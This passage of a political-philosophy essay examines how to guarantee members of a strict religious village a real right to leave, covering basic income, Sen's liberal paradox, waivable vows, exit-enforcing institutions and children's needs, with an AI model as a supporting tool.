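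Software can't do all of this alone. The assistant can send Ruth a copy of her birth certificate, but a government office must replace a passport that her father has locked up. The assistant can book her a bed only if someone in town has agreed to keep one free.

A right to return makes leaving less risky, though it is not among Galston's conditions. The elders might have to keep a place for Ruth for a year, though not necessarily her old room or job. They could reasonably refuse to take back someone who had been violent.

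One missing item can make the others useless. Suppose Ruth needs information, schooling, a private channel, papers, money and a bed in order to leave, and each has an independent 90% chance of being available. Her chance of having all six is about 53%. An inspector who found each item "mostly working" might approve a guarantee that failed nearly half the time. In a village that two people leave each year, the success rate would take decades to measure, so the inspector would do better to test the items directly, for example by requesting a school record and timing the reply.

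### Money and the power to say no

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the political philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that property owners owe people without property an unconditional income large enough to cover their basic needs. He understands freedom as "the power to say no", the effective power to refuse to work with or for other people. Someone with access to unowned land could grow food and build a hut without anyone's permission. Once other people own all the land, a person without property can survive only by doing what some owner wants.

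Ruth's village fits this argument closely because the common fund owns the fields, the workshop and every house. She may refuse to work, but would then depend on the elders' charity for food.

A member would receive the income Widerquist proposes whether she left or stayed, so it would give her more than a payment on departure. With $1,500 a month in her own account, she could stop working until the elders agreed to discuss the fund. The elders might not care, now that the assistant does the accounts, but she could afford to refuse to work. The Mexican studies suggest the income could also provoke violence at home, so she would still need the private channel and somewhere to go.

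Paying $1,500 a month to all 200 adults would cost $3.6 million a year, which probably only a national government could afford, whereas giving a year's income to each of two people who left would cost $36,000. Critics of unconditional income object that it lets people live off others' work. Widerquist could reply that property owners can already live without working, and that the income compensates everyone else for being shut out of the owners' property.

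### Guaranteed choices and unanimous preferences

Guaranteed choices can block an outcome that everybody prefers, even in a group of two. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970).

Suppose a hospital in town offers the village one place on a week-long nursing course. Ruth most wants her neighbour Esther to go, because she thinks a week in town would persuade Esther to support a vote on the fund. Esther thinks the town is full of temptation and would prefer nobody to go, but she would rather go herself than have Ruth go, because she considers Ruth's faith weaker.

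| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Esther goes | Ruth goes | Nobody goes |
| Esther | Nobody goes | Esther goes | Ruth goes |

The assistant must let each woman choose between taking the place herself and leaving it empty, and it must never settle on an outcome if both women prefer another. Together, these rules exclude all three possible outcomes. The assistant can't leave the place empty, because Ruth would rather take it. It can't send Esther, because she would rather leave the place empty. It can't send Ruth, because both women would rather Esther went.

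Sen proved that if a method of collective choice guarantees at least two people even one such choice each, it can't avoid this conflict for every possible set of preferences. He concluded that unanimous preferences shouldn't always win. That seems right here, since much of the trouble comes from what each woman wants the other to do. An assistant that protected a guaranteed minimum would let Ruth go, even though both women would have preferred Esther to be on the bus.

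The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive such rights. Ruth could give up the place on condition that Esther took it, and both would be happier. But once Ruth has given it up, Esther gets her favourite outcome by staying at home, so someone would have to force her to go. The two women should be free to make this bargain, but an assistant that forced Esther to leave the village would violate the freedom it was supposed to protect.

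With a high ξ, the power formula can protect a person's last bit of choice even more strictly. Heitzig and Potham link this strictness to work on minimal individual rights by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura (1996). Since their AI doesn't know Ruth's goals, it might protect her last choice even if she wanted to give it up.

### Vows and shared property

Some people want to give up choices. Suppose Miriam, who is 30, wants to give her community everything she owns and promise to stay for life. The promise would mean less to her if she could cancel it at any time.

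Liberals have long faced the problem of whether a free person may give up her freedom, as Webb (2006) notes in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State*. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free society would allow such a contract.

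A guaranteed minimum can let Miriam live by her vow and still leave if she changes her mind. She can give away her property and stay for 50 years without the elders holding her passport. Keeping it in a bank's safe does her no harm if she never regrets the vow, and she will need it if she does. Members should therefore be unable to waive the right to leave, the private channel, their papers or a place to go.

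Money is harder to guarantee, because poverty may be the purpose of the vow. An outside bank could hold an account that paid Miriam only if she left, so that she owned nothing while she stayed. If even that went against her conscience, she could waive the money for a fixed period, such as five years, and then decide in private whether to renew the waiver. A time limit would matter more if medicine greatly extended people's lives, since a promise for life might then last for centuries.

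The Catholic Church already uses delays of this kind, which protect members from making hasty promises. Under its 1983 Code of Canon Law, a novice in a religious order spends at least a year there and then normally takes temporary vows for three to six years before taking any for life. The Church can release her even from lifelong vows. If she leaves, the order must treat her fairly and charitably, but it owes her no pay for her work, so she may still end up poor.

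If the elders asked everyone to sign a waiver at 18, the floor would disappear for nearly the whole village within a generation. Members should therefore have the full floor for several years as adults before they can waive any of it, and the elders shouldn't be able to make housing or work depend on signing.

Members could still make ordinary commitments. If Ruth promised a customer two years of work and left after one, she might owe reasonable damages. English and American courts usually award money in such cases instead of ordering someone to keep working.

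### An enforcer that nobody can leave

The national government could enforce all this in Ruth's village, but if a government ran the assistant itself, someone else would have to enforce the minimum against it. Many hopeful accounts of the future have this difficulty. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts accounts of how the world might go well after AI transforms it. In the group it calls liberal pluralist, communities live by different values, and the right to leave prevents any of them from imposing its values on everyone.

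In the classic version, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines that anyone can create a world and that its inhabitants may leave to create their own. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather be in another that would accept them. Since worlds compete for members, each person can expect to receive roughly what her presence adds to a world. In real life, communities take the place of worlds, and each can be as strict as its members like, within a framework that stops it from imposing its rules on outsiders.

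The argument is weaker if AI does most of a community's work. If Ruth would add almost nothing to any community, none has much reason to compete for her, and she may have nowhere to go even if she is free to leave.

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes more of the institutions that a right to leave would need. In it, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands, and like-minded people sail off to found communities on them. A central authority called UniGov prevents wars between the communities. Anyone who wants to leave an island can get a free ticket from a UniGov embassy. The capital accepts everyone, so those who leave always have somewhere to go, and groups who dislike every existing island can get a ship and found a new community on another.

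Alexander thinks free tickets are not enough for children, who may not know that they can leave or may believe that leaving would be wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Whatever else children learn, they must take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other islands and explains how to ask to leave.

This covers several items on the list, but it depends heavily on that class. Each island may decide how much contact it has with outside information, so the elders of a strict island could block nearly all other outside information. Alexander also does not say who chooses the teachers, who commands the army, or how islanders could remove a corrupt official. If anyone obstructs a departure, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". This may be a joke, but such a punishment could harm the parents of the person leaving. Fines on the officials responsible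 would be a better deterrent.

Alexander doubts that his scheme is practical. He observes that Americans can already move between 50 states with different laws, but few do so for political reasons because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. So even a well-funded right to leave might put little pressure on bad rulers.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) reconsiders Nozick's framework for a world with very capable AI. In one passage, Aaron Aggarwal points out that AI that screens the messages and people entering a community can stop one culture from overwhelming the rest, but can also trap members and suppress dissent. A central authority like UniGov could itself impose such controls. Aggarwal thinks any solution depends on making the defences selective, though nobody knows whether that is possible.

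Ramsahoye proposes that a democratic world federation protect people's freedom to leave one society and enter another. If a regime used its independence to trap its members, the federation might intervene with targeted, non-violent measures. That would deal with a government that ran an oppressive AI assistant, but it raises the question of who would restrain the federation.

An authority that can make every community respect exit rights must be able to overrule all of them, so nobody can be allowed to escape its power. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the problem of a "non-exitable enforcement layer". The survey notes that liberals traditionally accept the state in this role, but suggests that the problem may be harder when AI makes some parties vastly more capable than others. It finds no clear account of the courts, treaties or other institutions that would enforce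 exit rights.

AI could also undermine the right to leave by removing the desire to use it. The survey points out that someone could design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control which minds people may create, a far greater power than paying for members' travel.

Letting whole communities leave the enforcer's jurisdiction would not solve the problem. Webb examines theories that would let a majority in any territory form its own state. If 150 of the village's 200 adults voted for independence, Ruth could lose both her guarantee and the government that enforces it. Webb argues that liberals who defend such a right to secede must either limit it to groups trapped in illiberal states or accept that a new state may give its citizens unequal rights, provided that all of them have a right of exit. That right would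 be worth little to Ruth unless someone outside the new state could enforce it.

### Existing institutions as enforcers

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), doubt that the far future needs radically new institutions. They argue for building on markets governed by democracy, adapted to conditions such as AI workers and settlements in space. They note that Karl Marx correctly identified dangerous trends in early industry but did not foresee that liberal democracies would respond by building welfare states, or that wages would rise.

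Their vision includes many levels of government, with fewer shared rules at the broader levels. An exit guarantee could use the same structure. A national law might cover Ruth's schooling, wages and school record, while an international treaty might cover only passports, asylum and basic safety. This division would fit existing human-rights law better than having a world government inspect every village school.

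Goldstein and Salib also explain why democratic leaders tend to provide things that everyone can use. Suppose the village has $101,000 to spend. A leader who needs the support of seven elders could give each of them about $14,400. A leader who needs 101 of the 200 adults could give each supporter only $1,000. A $101,000 school laboratory worth $2,000 to every adult would therefore win more support in an election than cash payments, while the seven elders would prefer the cash.

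This is a good argument for giving Ruth a vote, but a vote doesn't guarantee that she can leave. If only three people expect to need a fund for leavers, most voters may prefer to spend the money on the laboratory. Goldstein and Salib recognise that some rights need protection from majorities, and cite the US Bill of Rights. An exit guarantee needs the same protection, with an independent court to enforce it and a demanding procedure for changing it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly suggests that a constitution can be hard to change without being permanent.

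Goldstein and Salib also doubt that one institution will come to dominate the world, since none ever has, and elections and separated powers exist partly to prevent it. Dividing the enforcer's powers could make it safer too. A school inspector could check lessons, a bank could hold the money, a court could hear complaints, and the AI's supplier could protect the private channel without being able to change the rules. This resembles Shachar's division of authority. Ruth still couldn't leave the system as a whole, so she would need a vote on who runs it.

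Their argument is less reassuring inside the village, where the elders are already the dominant institution. They also expect isolation to be dangerous, because someone who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome ideas may die there, but AI could make life in the desert quite comfortable. Existing institutions can protect Ruth only if their inspectors and courts can reach her.

### Whether the floor imposes liberal values

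The elders could object that the guaranteed minimum makes them teach liberalism. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* contrasts two kinds of liberal. The first thinks the state should generally correct a community that limits women's education. The second tends to see no wrong for the state to correct as long as women can leave. The guaranteed minimum requires some of the schooling that the first kind wants, even though it might seem to suit the second.

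The political theorist George Crowder combines strong exit rights with an education in choosing for oneself. Jones, in *Crowder's Value Pluralism*, accepts that this may benefit both individuals and society, but argues that it narrows the range of values people can live by, so that a liberalism meant to protect variety would end up reducing it.

The guaranteed minimum could require less than the education Crowder describes. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) proposes that schools aim only to give students a reasonable ability to leave a community when membership becomes too painful, without needing to turn them into people who rationally choose all their beliefs. Ruth's teachers could still teach her that the elders were right about God, provided she also learned some chemistry and knew that other people disagreed.

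Even this guaranteed minimum isn't neutral. According to *Mill and Barry on the Foundations of Liberal Rights*, Mill defended children's right to a decent education partly because it helps them make up their own minds. The minimum would inevitably have some of the same effect. A community that depends on members never hearing about alternatives couldn't comply without changing. But Galston's answer to its leaders is a good one. In Green's summary, people may choose narrow lives for themselves but may not force others to share them, or stop someone who has lost the faith from leaving.

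### Communities that lose members

A guaranteed minimum could shrink even a community that treats its members well. Suppose births exceed deaths by eight a year in Ruth's village of 400. If four people leave each year, the village grows by four. If the guaranteed minimum raises departures to 12, the village shrinks by four a year, and at that pace it would be empty in a century.

Paying people who leave also makes shared property less effective at keeping members. In the earlier kibbutz example, common property had to be worth $10,000 a year to keep the highest earners. A $10,000 payment on departure, spread over five years, would raise the required value to $12,000 a year. Some members who would have stayed and supported their neighbours might leave.

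Those who remain would suffer a loss, especially old people who had counted on younger members to look after them. That is a reason to help those who remain, but not to keep Ruth there. The state could fund both the leavers' payments and care for the elderly. For an Indigenous nation, it should pay leavers in cash and leave common land alone, so that they don't have to sell the land to outsiders.

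Communities may also want to recover what they spent on a member's education. Nozick described someone whose community had paid for her training in return for a promise to use it there. Alexander suggests extra taxes for people who move away from a high-tax community after benefiting from its schools. But he notes that a lesbian who left might then have to support the community that had oppressed her, so he would send the tax to UniGov instead.

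A child never agreed to repay the cost of her schooling, so she shouldn't owe anything for it. An adult who accepted $6,000 for a bookkeeping course might fairly repay part of it from later wages. But repayment should never be a condition of leaving, the way payment was under the Peace of Augsburg.

### What children would need

Children pose a problem even for Galston's account. Green observes that Galston allows parents considerable power over their children, and that his book's index lists parents' rights but not children's. Galston argues that parents usually understand their own children better than officials do. Green asks whether that is true of straight parents with a gay child, or religious parents with a sceptical one.

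The guaranteed minimum for adults would be useless or dangerous to a small child. Nobody should send a nine-year-old to the city because she has quarrelled with her mother. A child's minimum would have to protect the choices she will have later, so her parents shouldn't be able to waive her science lessons or let the elders read her private questions. She could contact an independent adult if someone hurt her, and gain more control over her papers and schooling in her teens.

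This would still leave parents with enormous influence, since they would choose their child's home, her religion and most of the people she spends time with. Nozick thought children must somehow learn about other ways of life, but recognised that their communities might want to hide some of those alternatives. An hour a week with a neutral tutor is unlikely to outweigh everything else a child hears, though it might be enough for her to know whom to call if she wants to leave at 18.

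### A floor on paper

The elders could also provide every item and still make leaving unbearable. Ruth might have her papers, $18,000 and a room in town, but find that her mother wouldn't answer the phone. This is what Barry calls an associative cost, and he thinks the state should leave such costs alone.

The guaranteed minimum can limit organised punishment without forcing anyone to be friendly. The elders could still expel Ruth from worship, but they could not take back her parents' house because she left or fine her brother for visiting her. The assistant would have to deliver her messages to any relative willing to receive them, without telling the elders, so that a mother who shunned her in public could still write to her in private.

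If Ruth's mother sincerely doesn't want to write, no guarantee will change that. Ruth may reasonably decide to stay for her mother's sake, and an inspector who finds that she has everything on the list will not know how much she gave up by staying.
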